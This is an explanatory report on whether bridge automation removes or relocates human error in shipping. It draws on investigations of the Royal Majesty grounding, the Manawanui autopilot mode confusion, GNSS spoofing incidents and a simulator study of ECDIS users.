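# Does Automation Remove Human Error or Relocate It? Evidence from Maritime Casualty Investigations

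## Ships' bridges, accident investigators and the meaning of human error

Over the past few decades, merchant ships have automated much of the work of navigation. Satellite receivers find the ship's position, autopilots steer, and electronic charts warn of shallow water. Ships still run aground and collide, and the official investigations into those accidents form a long public record of what happens when skilled people go from doing a job to supervising equipment that does it. Some readers of that record think each automated task eliminates a class of human error. Others think the error moves elsewhere, perhaps to the equipment's installation or settings, or to the officer who has to notice that something is wrong. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what an officer on a ship's bridge does, who writes the accident reports and under what rules, and what investigators mean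 by "human error".

### The officer's work and the machines that share it

The bridge is the room from which officers navigate the ship. At sea, one officer at a time is in charge of it, usually for four hours at a stretch. This officer of the watch answers to the master (the captain) and may work alone or with a seaman as lookout. The officer must know where the ship is, keep it on its planned route, stay clear of other ships, and keep a lookout.

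Moll (2021), in *Humans are still in charge*, recalls that only a couple of decades ago watchkeepers took position lines and plotted them on charts to make "fixes". Near a coast, a position line usually comes from a compass bearing. The officer sights a lighthouse, reads its direction, and rules a pencil line through it on the paper chart. The ship is somewhere on that line. A bearing of another landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Careful officers took a third bearing. The three lines usually formed a small triangle, and a large one meant that at least one bearing was bad. Between fixes, officers used dead reckoning, estimating the position from the last known one, the heading and the speed, without correcting for wind or current. A ship that makes 15 knots and fixes its position every 15 minutes covers 3.75 nautical miles between fixes.

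Today a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS receiver, computes the ship's position about once a second. The Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), an approved computer chart that can replace the paper one, shows this position as a ship symbol moving across the screen. The process involves no pencil work or arithmetic and produces no triangle.

Officers still plan the route before departure as straight legs between waypoints. When they used paper charts, they compared each fix with the pencilled track, judged how far wind and current had pushed the ship, and gave the helmsman a new heading. An autopilot now holds the heading, and on more integrated bridges it also follows the planned track and corrects for drift. ECDIS checks the route in advance for charted dangers.

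To avoid a collision, an officer watches the compass bearing of the other ship. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships are on course to collide. Radar sets now track other ships and calculate how close each will pass and when. Through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), each ship also broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio, so the officer can identify the ships on the radar. The accuracy of these data depends on the other ship's instruments.

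Lookout is the least automated task on the bridge. The international collision rules still require a lookout by sight and hearing. The best-known device in this area, the bridge watch alarm, monitors the officer rather than the sea. It sounds unless the officer responds at intervals to show that someone is awake and present. The alarm became compulsory in stages from July 2011 and must be running whenever the ship is underway at sea.

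One GNSS receiver commonly supplies the position to ECDIS, AIS and a track-following autopilot, so an officer who compares their displays may be seeing the same receiver's position on each.

### When ECDIS became compulsory

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes shipping's safety rules, adopted performance standards for electronic charts in the 1990s. According to IMO's *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)*, it agreed in 2000 to let ECDIS satisfy the duty to carry charts, and in 2009 it made the system mandatory by amending the Safety of Life at Sea convention, the main treaty on ship safety. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2011, and the requirement was then extended in stages to ships on international voyages. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2010) set out these stages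 in *Navigation Safety* by ship type, size (in gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume) and date of building.

| Type of ship | Gross tonnage | New ships: compulsory if built on or after | Older ships: compulsory from the first survey on or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 500 and over | 1 July 2012 | 1 July 2014 |
| Tanker | 3,000 and over | 1 July 2012 | 1 July 2015 |
| Other cargo | 50,000 and over | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2016 |
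| Other cargo | 20,000 to 50,000 | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2017 |
| Other cargo | 10,000 to 20,000 | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2018 |
| Other cargo | 3,000 to 10,000 | 1 July 2014 | No duty |

The rule does not cover cargo ships under 3,000 gross tonnage or older ones under 10,000. Governments could also exempt an older ship due to leave service within two years of its compliance date. The dates matter when interpreting casualties, because the owner of an ordinary merchant ship that ran aground with ECDIS in 2008 had chosen to fit it, while by 2018 most large ships carried it because the rule required it.

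### What a safety investigation is for

After a serious accident, several inquiries with different purposes may start at once. A safety investigation tries to find out why the accident happened so that it does not happen again. In Britain, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) does this work. It dates from 1989, according to its *Reform of Statutory Instrument 2012 No. 1743*, and its inspectors come from nautical, engineering, naval architecture and fishing backgrounds. MAIB's *Information Leaflet* (2026) lists four questions for inspectors: what happened, how, why, and how to prevent a repeat. MAIB does not apportion blame or bring prosecutions. Its recommendations have no legal force, though anyone who receives one must report whether they accept it.

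*The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026* (2026), in force since 15 May 2026, make preventing future accidents the sole objective of an investigation and bar inspectors from apportioning blame "except so far as is necessary to achieve its objective". Inspectors would struggle without that exception, because they cannot explain most groundings without describing what somebody did wrong. Much of the protection for witnesses therefore comes from limits on how others may use the material. A court deciding liability may not admit an MAIB report unless it makes a special order, and interview statements stay confidential on similar terms. Anyone whom a report could harm gets a draft and 30 days to object. The Chief Inspector may give the police wreckage, photographs and some recordings, but the regulations do not list interview statements among the material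 that may be handed over.

All this is meant to encourage witnesses to speak candidly. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Inside the Marine Accident Investigation Board with Simon Graves*, MAIB's Graves says it is "quite amazing" how many witnesses mistake his colleagues for the regulator. One of the first things investigators do on arrival is explain that they don't assign blame or liability.

The American equivalent is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also covers aircraft, railways and roads. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". The NTSB and the US Coast Guard collect evidence together, but the NTSB alone determines the "probable cause". Companies whose staff or products were involved, such as the maker of an autopilot, may join the investigation, lend technical staff and propose findings. Lawyers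 and representatives of claimants may not serve as party representatives. NTSB reports have stronger legal protection than British ones, because the U.S. Code keeps every part of them out of civil suits for damages arising from the accident. The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB) worked with MAIB on a study of how officers use ECDIS.

A court, by contrast, decides who is liable or guilty, using evidence that opposing sides present and challenge. Cross-examination tests a witness harder than an inspector's interview does, but a court answers only the questions in dispute. A judge who has found an officer negligent may have no reason to ask why the alarm was so easy to ignore, whereas safety investigators can trace the causes back to the designer, the trainer or the regulator. In a safety report, a "cause" is therefore something that people could change to prevent the next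 accident, while in court it tends to mean something that someone must be held responsible for.

Naval courts of inquiry, despite their name, belong mostly with the safety investigations. On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa, and it sank the next day. All 75 people aboard survived. The Chief of Navy assembled a court of inquiry. Such courts take sworn evidence in private, and according to a Defence Force statement that Scoop published, they do not set out to determine guilt and other proceedings cannot use their evidence. But the navy was investigating itself, unlike an independent body such as MAIB, and the inquiry still led to disciplinary action. In New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, the Chief of Navy said that because the inquiry had identified human error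 as the cause, a separate disciplinary process would have to follow. DCN's *Court Martial for Manawanui officers* (2026) reported that by March 2026 three officers faced charges, one of them for negligently causing the loss of the ship.

Investigators also choose most of their cases. British law obliges MAIB to investigate only a "very serious" casualty (the loss of the ship, a death, or severe environmental damage) on a British ship that the international investigation code covers. The Chief Inspector decides whether to investigate the rest. An accident that a machine prevented usually leaves no file. The reports are therefore good evidence of how errors happen, but not of how often they happen.

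### Slips, mistakes and hidden conditions

Writers on shipping commonly attribute more than 80% of accidents to human error. *Effective Learning from Safety Events Reporting Takes Two* (Carrera Arce, 2021) repeats the figure to criticize the term, which covers very different things. The psychologist James Reason distinguished them in *Human Error* (1990), and his distinctions have shaped accident investigation ever since.

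A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan, as when an officer reads 127 degrees from the compass and writes down 172. Reason calls the related failure of memory, such as forgetting to plot the fix, a lapse. In a mistake, the officer does what they intended but the plan is wrong, as when they take an accurate bearing of a lighthouse they have misidentified. People tend to catch their own slips because the result looks odd. Mistakes are harder for the officer to notice because everything they do fits what they believe.

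Slips and mistakes by the people on the spot are active failures, and their effects show almost at once. Reason contrasted these with what he later called latent conditions, weaknesses that designers, managers, installers or trainers build into a system long before the accident and that do no harm until circumstances expose them. For example, a technician might enter the wrong antenna position into a ship's equipment, so that every position it shows is 80 metres out. The error would not matter in mid-ocean, but three years later, with a different crew aboard, it could put the ship on the rocks in a narrow channel.

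The *Manawanui* case involved more than one kind of error. The interim inquiry found that the crew thought the ship's thruster controls had failed when it was still on autopilot, which was a mistake. It also found that nobody made the standard check that the ship was under manual control, which could have been a lapse or a gap in training. About four months later, New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) summarised the final inquiry, which added twelve further factors behind the direct causes.

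IMO's casualty investigation code asks investigators to look beyond the immediate evidence for conditions that may be remote from the accident. But Carrera Arce cites a review of accident reports in which Schröder-Hinrichs and colleagues found fewer organisational factors than the IMO guidelines would suggest, and too many at the lower end of the organisation. If automation has moved error from the bridge to the design office, investigators who look mainly at the bridge will miss part of it. They will write that the officer failed to monitor the position, which may be true, but leave out why the display made a false position look like a good one.

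### Removal and relocation

Removal is the claim that giving a task to a machine eliminates the errors people made in it, so that accidents fall. There are good reasons to believe it. An officer who no longer takes bearings cannot misread them. A satellite receiver works as well at four in the morning as at noon, and it fixes the position every second, compared with every few minutes at best for an officer. Engineers who find a fault in a machine can correct it across a fleet, but they cannot do the same for tiredness. Automation also saves the officer time. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Electronic chart display and information system* argues that ECDIS reduces workload, so the officer of the watch has more time for lookout and for avoiding collisions.

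IMO is probably the most authoritative body to hold something like this view. It calls the safety benefits of ECDIS "undeniable", citing formal risk assessments and years of voluntary use. But neither IMO nor AMSA claims that error disappears, and IMO describes ECDIS as complex software whose safe use depends on seafarers, manufacturers, chart producers, maintenance providers, shipowners and trainers. A sceptic would look for relocated errors among much the same groups.

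Sceptics argue that automation moves error to another person, task or time, such as design, installation, setting up, monitoring or taking over. Moll, MAIB's Chief Inspector when he wrote, bases his version of this argument on nearly 20 years of investigating accidents. He writes that most of the old tasks are now automatic and the human is "reduced to the role of monitor" but must still intervene in time to make the critical decisions. The machine's reliability makes this worse, because the more often it is right, the less reason people see to check it, and the skills needed for checking fade. The person must then take over at the hardest moment and with the least practice. Carrera Arce similarly argues that automation changes the work and so brings new kinds of error.

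Moll's long experience as an accident investigator also limits his evidence, because investigators see the voyages that went wrong. He wants better training and equipment for the people left in charge, not a return to manual methods.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Errors could move, as Moll describes, and accidents could still fall if the new errors are rarer or easier to catch than the old ones. The practical question is whether automation prevents more accidents than it adds, counting both the new ones it causes and those people used to avert but no longer do. Flat accident rates as automation spreads would count against the claim that it removes error. The relocation claim would be weakened if investigators examined the design, settings and monitoring and found only errors that crews made just as often with paper charts. A single casualty can't refute either claim, but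 it can show in detail where one error went.

### Four questions for any casualty

Four questions bring that out:

1. What task did the machine take over?
2. What new task did it create?
3. Who erred, and when?
4. How long did the error stay hidden?

The fourth is easy to overlook. An officer who misplotted a fix on paper would often find out at the next fix, minutes later, when the ship seemed to have jumped sideways. A wrong setting can go unnoticed for months, because nothing on the bridge looks different until the setting matters.

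Moll illustrates the questions with an example from outside navigation. The chief officer of a container ship that can carry 22,000 standard boxes receives a stowage plan from a computer ashore, and the computer's algorithms do not match the ship's manual for securing cargo. The computer has taken over the loading calculation, and the chief officer now has to check a plan that he or she did not write against the manual. If there is an error, somebody ashore made it, possibly when choosing the algorithm, long before this cargo existed. It stays hidden until the chief officer finds the mismatch or the stack of containers collapses at sea.

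## Navigating on a wrong position: the Royal Majesty and satellite interference

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* navigated on a wrong position for more than 33 hours without noticing. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the night of 10 June 1995, about 17 nautical miles west of where the officers thought it was. The weather was clear, the sea was calm and the officers were rested. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost sailings cost about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage almost hour by hour.

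### From Bermuda to the shoal

The ship had two radio receivers for finding its position, one using GPS and the other Loran-C, a system of land-based transmitters that was more accurate close to the American coast. Before the ship left on 9 June, the navigator tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" order. When the harbour pilot left at about 12:30, the navigator compared the two receivers and found that the positions they gave were within about a mile of each other. He had already set the autopilot to follow the programmed track.

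At 12:52, about 52 minutes after departure, the GPS receiver lost its signal. The aerial cable, which lay unsecured on a part of the bridge roof where people sometimes walked, had come away from its connector. The signal returned briefly and then failed for good at about 13:12. The NTSB could not establish why the cable had come loose, but someone may have tripped on it or damaged it during maintenance.

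Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which ignores wind and current, but kept displaying latitude and longitude in the same size and format. The watch officers plotted those positions on the paper chart every hour. Meanwhile, an east-north-easterly wind and the current it created pushed the ship sideways.

The crew's first good chance to notice the wrong position came the next evening. The approach to Boston runs through a pair of one-way traffic lanes, and a buoy called BA marks their southern entrance. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo 7 miles ahead, where he expected BA. The ship passed it at about 19:20, but the glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing what it was. He told the master that they had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar, but didn't mention that he had never seen it. The echo was probably another buoy, AR, which marks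 a wreck.

The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. At 21:45 the master telephoned to ask whether he had seen the next buoy, BB, and he said yes, although he had not. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy.

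The master came to the bridge at about 22:00, saw that the chart and the radar map both showed the ship on its track, and left ten minutes later. Then a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. At 22:20 the ship veered sharply. The master ran back, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond.

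### Why the equipment gave so little warning

The American company Raytheon had designed the GPS receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was complete, so a fallback to dead reckoning was a sensible feature. When the receiver lost the satellites it did four things:

- It chirped for one second in total.
- It showed the letters SOL (no satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) on its small screen.
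- It closed a switch that could have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
- It changed a marker in the data it sent to other instruments from "valid" to "invalid".

The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the main console. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), a study of the grounding from the crew's point of view, reports that the receiver's warning letters were about one-sixth the height of the position figures. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them.

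The autopilot came from a German company, STN Atlas. The receiver and autopilot communicated in NMEA 0183, an industry data format in which a short code identifies the type of instrument sending each message. The format's list of receiver modes had no entry for dead reckoning, so Raytheon kept the GPS code in both modes and relied on the "invalid" marker to signal a problem to other equipment. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, and it did not program the autopilot to read the marker. The receiver instead sent a stream of believable, changing positions, each marked invalid, and the autopilot steered by them.

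The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the marker. STN Atlas had heard during the ship's construction that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but nobody had told it about the dead-reckoning fallback.

Two autopilot alarms, both set by the crew to a limit of 200 metres, might still have caught the error. The position-fix alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate. But the autopilot and the GPS receiver took heading and speed from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so their estimates agreed. The off-track alarm measured the distance between the GPS position and the programmed track. The autopilot was steering to keep that position on the track, so the distance stayed small however far the ship had strayed from it.

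The depth alarm did not depend on GPS. At sea the crew normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to 0 to stop it sounding continuously, and on this voyage nobody changed it back. At the 3-metre setting it would have sounded several times as the ship crossed the outer shoals, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, or more than 9 miles at 14 knots.

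### How soon the error could have come to light

The size of the error roughly indicates how early a good second position would have exposed it. The ship grounded about 33.5 hours after the first loss of signal.

- Average drift: 17 miles ÷ 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 knot
- Alarm limit: 200 metres ≈ 0.11 mile
- Time to drift that far: 0.11 mile ÷ 0.5 knot ≈ 0.21 hour, or about 13 minutes

A perfect, independent position would therefore have been more than 200 metres from the false one by about 13:05 on the first afternoon.

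This calculation treats the drift as steady, although it was not. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have raised a current of 0.32 knot, or about 8 miles a day. Over the whole voyage, that accounts for about 11 miles of the drift and leaves 6 to the wind on the ship's tall sides and to other currents. GPS on this ship was accurate only to about 100 metres, which at a drift of half a knot could bring the alarm forward or delay it by some six minutes. The calculation also assumes that something was comparing the independent position with the false one. With a healthy GPS signal, the autopilot would have corrected the drift as it went, and there would have been no alarm.

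Loran-C was imperfect too, and near Bermuda the navigator expected it to differ from GPS by up to a mile. Half a knot of drift would take two hours to exceed that difference. By late afternoon on the first day, an officer comparing the two positions would have had reason to worry.

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because at the average rate of drift the GPS position was about 14 miles off by 17:00, and Loran-C should have put the ship to the west of it. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C receiver was faulty, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

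The same calculation helps to explain why the chief officer mistook the AR buoy for BA. AR lies 15 miles from BA, on a bearing of 248 degrees. By 19:20 the ship had drifted about 15 miles, and a wind from the east-north-east pushes a ship towards roughly 248 degrees. The error in the ship's position therefore nearly matched the distance and direction from BA to AR. The chief officer looked for BA where it should have been relative to the false position and found AR there. The NTSB attributed this to coincidence, which is probably right.

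### Independent sources

Navigators are supposed to check one source of position against another, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* thought they had. The check works only if the sources are independent, meaning that no single fault can make them all wrong in the same way.

| Check | Where the information came from | Could it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly fixes on the paper chart | GPS receiver | No |
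| Ship's position on the radar map | GPS receiver | No |
| Autopilot's own estimate | Same gyrocompass and speed log as the receiver | No |
| Radar echo taken for BA | Radar, but the officer identified it from the GPS position | Only with a sighting of the buoy |
| Loran-C | Transmitters on land | Yes |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Yes, at 3 metres |
| Lookouts' reports | Eyesight | Yes |

The master required hourly plotting, presumably as a safeguard, but copying coordinates from a screen onto a chart could not reveal that the coordinates were wrong. The master's own visits to the bridge had the same weakness, because the chart and the radar map he looked at both took their position from the GPS receiver. The radar itself was independent of GPS and showed a real buoy at its true distance. However, the chief officer relied on the GPS position to decide which buoy it was, so the GPS error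 led him to misidentify it.

### Over-reliance, or a new way to go wrong?

Investigators and researchers agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to explain the officers' conduct. Lützhöft and Dekker write that "Human error does not vanish; automation changes its nature." They argue that automation changes people's work rather than simply handing it to machines, creates new paths to error, and delays the consequences, which also delays the chance to notice and recover.

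Lützhöft and Dekker's best evidence is the history of the aerial. The ship's superstructure used to block the satellite signals for a few minutes at a time. The radar map would then jump, which the crew called "chopping", and the position-fix alarm usually sounded. In February 1995 the company moved the aerial, and complaints about chopping declined. Lützhöft and Dekker think the move may be why the cable was exposed. They also point out that the officers had learned from chopping to recognise bad GPS data by a jumping map. When the cable parted, the map moved smoothly, and the officers took that as a sign that all was well.

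They interpret the rest of the voyage using the principle of local rationality, which holds that people act reasonably given their knowledge, goals and resources. At 20:00, for example, the second officer reduced his radar range from 12 miles to 6. This is normal practice near a coast because it shows nearby dangers more clearly, but it also kept Nantucket off the screen.

The NTSB listed four parts to the probable cause: the officers' over-reliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It named weak international standards for training and design as contributing factors. Lützhöft and Dekker criticize reports like this one for citing research showing that people monitor automation badly and then still saying that the crew should have done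 better.

They have a point about some passages. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know the limits of the position-fix alarm, yet called it inappropriate for them to rely on it. But the complaint is unfair to the report as a whole. Of the 22 conclusions, nine concern the conduct of the people on the bridge and another nine concern design, installation, training and standards. The recommendations went to manufacturers, the shipowner, the US Coast Guard and industry bodies.

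The account from the crew's point of view is weakest on the BB buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to the second officer, reporting the buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. But trust in the GPS explains only why the officer felt safe, not why he answered falsely when the master asked whether he had seen the buoy. The NTSB says that he deliberately misinformed the master, and the testimony better supports that reading.

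They also claim that adding automation to reduce human weakness "does not work", but one grounding cannot show that. The NTSB found that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when the two differed. This added automation would have given the crew a check that did not depend on GPS.

Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003) at the University of Bielefeld tested the causes more formally in *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*. They took pairs of facts from the NTSB report and asked whether the second would still have happened without the first. In their diagram, the failure to correct the error branches into the crew's checks, the depth alarm and the bridge system. Their analysis adds no new evidence, but it supports the view that the cable alone could not have put the ship aground.

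This case fits the idea that automation relocates human error. Dead reckoning had always drifted, and officers who did it by hand knew that their estimate got worse every hour. On the *Royal Majesty*, the drifting estimate was labelled as a satellite fix. The mismatch between the receiver and the autopilot had existed since the ship entered service in 1992, but it stayed hidden for three years before it mattered.

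### Jamming and spoofing

Radio interference can now cause the same trouble on many ships at once. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach a ship, so jamming drowns them in noise and leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. Press reports often call both "jamming". Spoofing is closer to what happened on the *Royal Majesty*, but it is worse in that a spoofed receiver may treat a false position as good, whereas the ship's Raytheon receiver marked its data as invalid.

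The most cited recent example is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground off Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. Three days later, The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) described the cause as a matter of speculation. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, then reported that Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, had concluded that fake signals gave the crew inaccurate positions. But Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed this.

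Interference in the area is well established. MSCIO (2025), a naval information service for merchant shipping, was still recording it in the Red Sea later that month and advised ships to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation methods. The ship's own AIS track is also clearly corrupt, since it placed the ship some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025).

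That jump shows that the ship's position data were bad, but it is weak evidence that they misled the crew, because no officer would believe a position in the desert. Spoofing could have led the ship onto the shoal only if there was also a false position close enough to the truth to be believed. Alternatively, the crew may have known the GPS was useless and navigated badly without it, which is a different kind of failure. Determining which happened would require the voyage recorder data and the officers' testimony. Liberia, the flag state, does not appear to have published an investigation report.

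The case of the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* is even less clear. They collided off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025, during the conflict between Iran and Israel. The UAE's energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, based on preliminary information (Aletihad, 2025). Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* noted that the ministry did not link the collision to electronic interference. Frontline, the owner of *Front Eagle*, told DW that the collision was unrelated to the conflict.

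Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* describes sustained interference with the ship's signals before the accident. Windward sells maritime tracking, so it has an interest in the subject. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that *Front Eagle* turned sharply right just before the collision, and that AIS plots show the two ships turning towards each other. Interference may have distorted those plots, because they rely on positions from the ships' own receivers.

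Officers can avoid a collision by radar and compass bearing without any satellite position, so interference alone would not explain this one. It could still have contributed, for instance by corrupting the AIS data on an officer's screen. A finding of misjudgement therefore does not rule out interference or establish what the officer was looking at. No flag-state report on this collision appears to be public either.

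Interference continued to spread in 2026. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported in November that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and that companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an episode far from any war, when seven ships approaching Long Beach made radio calls late on 29 January. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has advised mariners to plan for disruption and practise the alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

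These reports show how many ships are exposed, not how many come to harm. Crews who know their position is missing can often stop. MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026) reports that the survey company Fugro did so in the Gulf. War-related disruption, including jamming and limits on ship movements, cost the company €25 million in earnings. Fugro has begun fitting antennas and software that filter out jamming signals.

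### What officers do when the position disappears

A simulator experiment gives some idea of how crews cope. For *Identification of Weak Links in the ECDIS* (2021), Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues tested 105 deck officers at a maritime academy in Odesa. All had completed the standard ECDIS training, and they averaged 21.8 years at sea.

Each officer took a 236-metre car carrier east through the Singapore Strait in daylight, with good visibility, a one-knot current and five other ships under way. A few minutes into the exercise, the instructors cut both position sensors without warning, and the ship's position, course and speed over the ground disappeared from the displays. Radar still worked, and ECDIS could still run on dead reckoning.

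| Outcome | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grounding | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 89 | 10 | 2 |
| Safe passage | 12 | 81 | 10 |
| Officers taking part | 105 | 93 | 12 |

Only 11% succeeded at the first attempt. Pipchenko and colleagues report that most of the others, despite their long experience and rank, paid no attention to the GPS failure until the last moment, and either ran aground or passed too close to a hazard about 15 minutes after the failure. A ship in a one-knot current drifts a quarter of a mile in that time, which matters far more in a strait than it did off Bermuda.

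The study had no comparison group sailing the same passage with working GPS, so it cannot show how many of the 89 near misses were due to the failure. The researchers defined a near miss with their own formula, which set a minimum passing distance based on the size of the ship and the angle of approach. Only three officers grounded their ships, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the likelihood of grounding "increases dramatically". The sensors also went blank, which was presumably easier to notice than a plausible false position like the one on the *Royal Majesty*.

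The second attempt was more encouraging, as 81 of 93 officers got through safely. Some of that success must come from practice at navigating by radar, which Pipchenko and colleagues say is the only equipment on a modern bridge that can supply independent position lines, and some must come from the officers knowing that the GPS would fail. The study does not separate the two effects.

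## Confusion over who or what is steering

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were wrong about their ship's position. In another group of casualties, the officers knew roughly where they were, but when they tried to turn or stop, the ship did something else. They usually concluded that a machine had broken. In several of these cases nothing had broken, and nobody had noticed that an autopilot or a different set of levers on the same bridge was controlling the propellers or rudders.

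Mode confusion means acting as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another. Drivers can experience a mild version with cruise control. Lifting a foot from the accelerator slows the car when cruise control is off, but not when it is on. The confusion rarely lasts, because touching the brake cancels cruise control even if the driver has forgotten it was on.

On some ships, moving the manual controls does not disengage the autopilot the way pressing the brake pedal disengages a car's cruise control, so the officer must remember which mode applies. There may be little to remind the officer, because a ship on a steady heading looks the same in autopilot as under manual control. The difference matters only when somebody moves a lever and needs the ship to respond. In Reason's terms, the error begins as a lapse, when the officer forgets to switch, and becomes a mistake once the officer acts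 on the wrong belief. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver also changed mode almost silently, but that crew was only reading the receiver, not trying to steer with it.

### The *Manawanui* and its levers

The New Zealand survey ship *Manawanui* steered with two azimuth thrusters at its stern. These are propellers on mountings that swivel to push in any direction. The officer's lever sets both the angle of the thruster and its power. To stop the ship, the officer swings the thrusters round to push backwards and then adds power.

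In manual control, which the navy calls "in hand", the thrusters follow the levers in both angle and power. In autopilot, the system sets the angle to hold the heading. The court of inquiry could later tell the modes apart from the voyage data recorder, because in autopilot the port thruster stayed pointing fore and aft while the starboard one made the corrections.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs the evening of 5 October 2024 to the second. The ship was surveying uncharted water off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, ahead of a Commonwealth summit. It worked in strips, turning at the end of each.

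| Time | On the bridge | Thrusters and ship |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | Officer of the watch turns to 340°, in hand | Both thrusters follow the levers |
| 18:13:08 | Autopilot on | Starboard thruster holds 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | Officer moves the levers to turn to starboard | Angle does not follow; heading stays at 340° |
| 18:15:29 | More angle; power from 40% to about 50% | Heading stays at 340° |
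| 18:15:53 | Angle to 90°; power to about 75% | Heading stays at 340° |
| 18:16:43 | Levers astern; power to 80% | Actual angle clearly differs from the ordered one |
| 18:17:00 | Power to 100% | Both thrusters push ahead |
| 18:17:20 | Commanding officer arrives | Ship speeding up |
| 18:17:59 | Commanding officer says to turn instead of going astern | Ship strikes at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | Officer reports that he has shut the engines down | Thrust falls to zero |
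| 18:27:40 | Autopilot off | Thrusters respond to the levers again |

The officer of the watch knew how to change modes. According to the court's reading of the recorder, the ship had gone from autopilot to hand steering and back twice in the nine minutes before 18:13:08. He had made two successful turns in hand steering. For the next turn, he moved the levers without first taking the ship out of autopilot.

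The full-astern order made matters worse because the autopilot still controlled the thrusters' direction. The order increased their power but left them driving the ship ahead, so each further push on the levers drove it harder towards the reef. At about 18:15 the *Manawanui* had been making some 6 knots, roughly half a nautical mile from the reef. At that speed it would have reached the reef in five minutes, but it struck after about three. The distance is rounded, so the comparison is loose, but the attempts to stop probably brought the grounding forward by between one and two minutes.

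### Why it looked like a broken thruster

At 18:15:57 the officer of the watch told his supervisor that he had "no steering to starboard". In the next minute and a half they tried or ordered the bow thruster, a turn to port using wind and sea, full astern, an emergency shutdown and the anchors, but nobody mentioned the autopilot.

The diagnosis was plausible for several reasons. The week before, a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day. At 18:13:36, less than half a minute after the autopilot went back on, the officer and the supervisor were discussing machinery breakdown drills and how to get the anchors ready, so they were already thinking about breakdowns. Runaway machinery was also an easier explanation for what the ship did, because people think of an autopilot as a device that holds a heading, and few would guess that it could turn "full astern" into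 "full ahead".

Steering gear also fails, so an officer whose ship will not turn has to take a breakdown seriously. The cargo ship *BBC Africa* lost its steering while leaving the Houston Ship Channel in August 2023 and hit a moored bulk carrier. Its crew had found no fault in tests before departure, but the NTSB traced the accident to a failed component, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025). In November 2026 a tanker ran into a cruise ship in New Orleans. Scripps News' *Officials say a tanker's steering failed before it crashed* (2026) reported that, according to the NTSB's first findings, a steering failure had left the rudder stuck.

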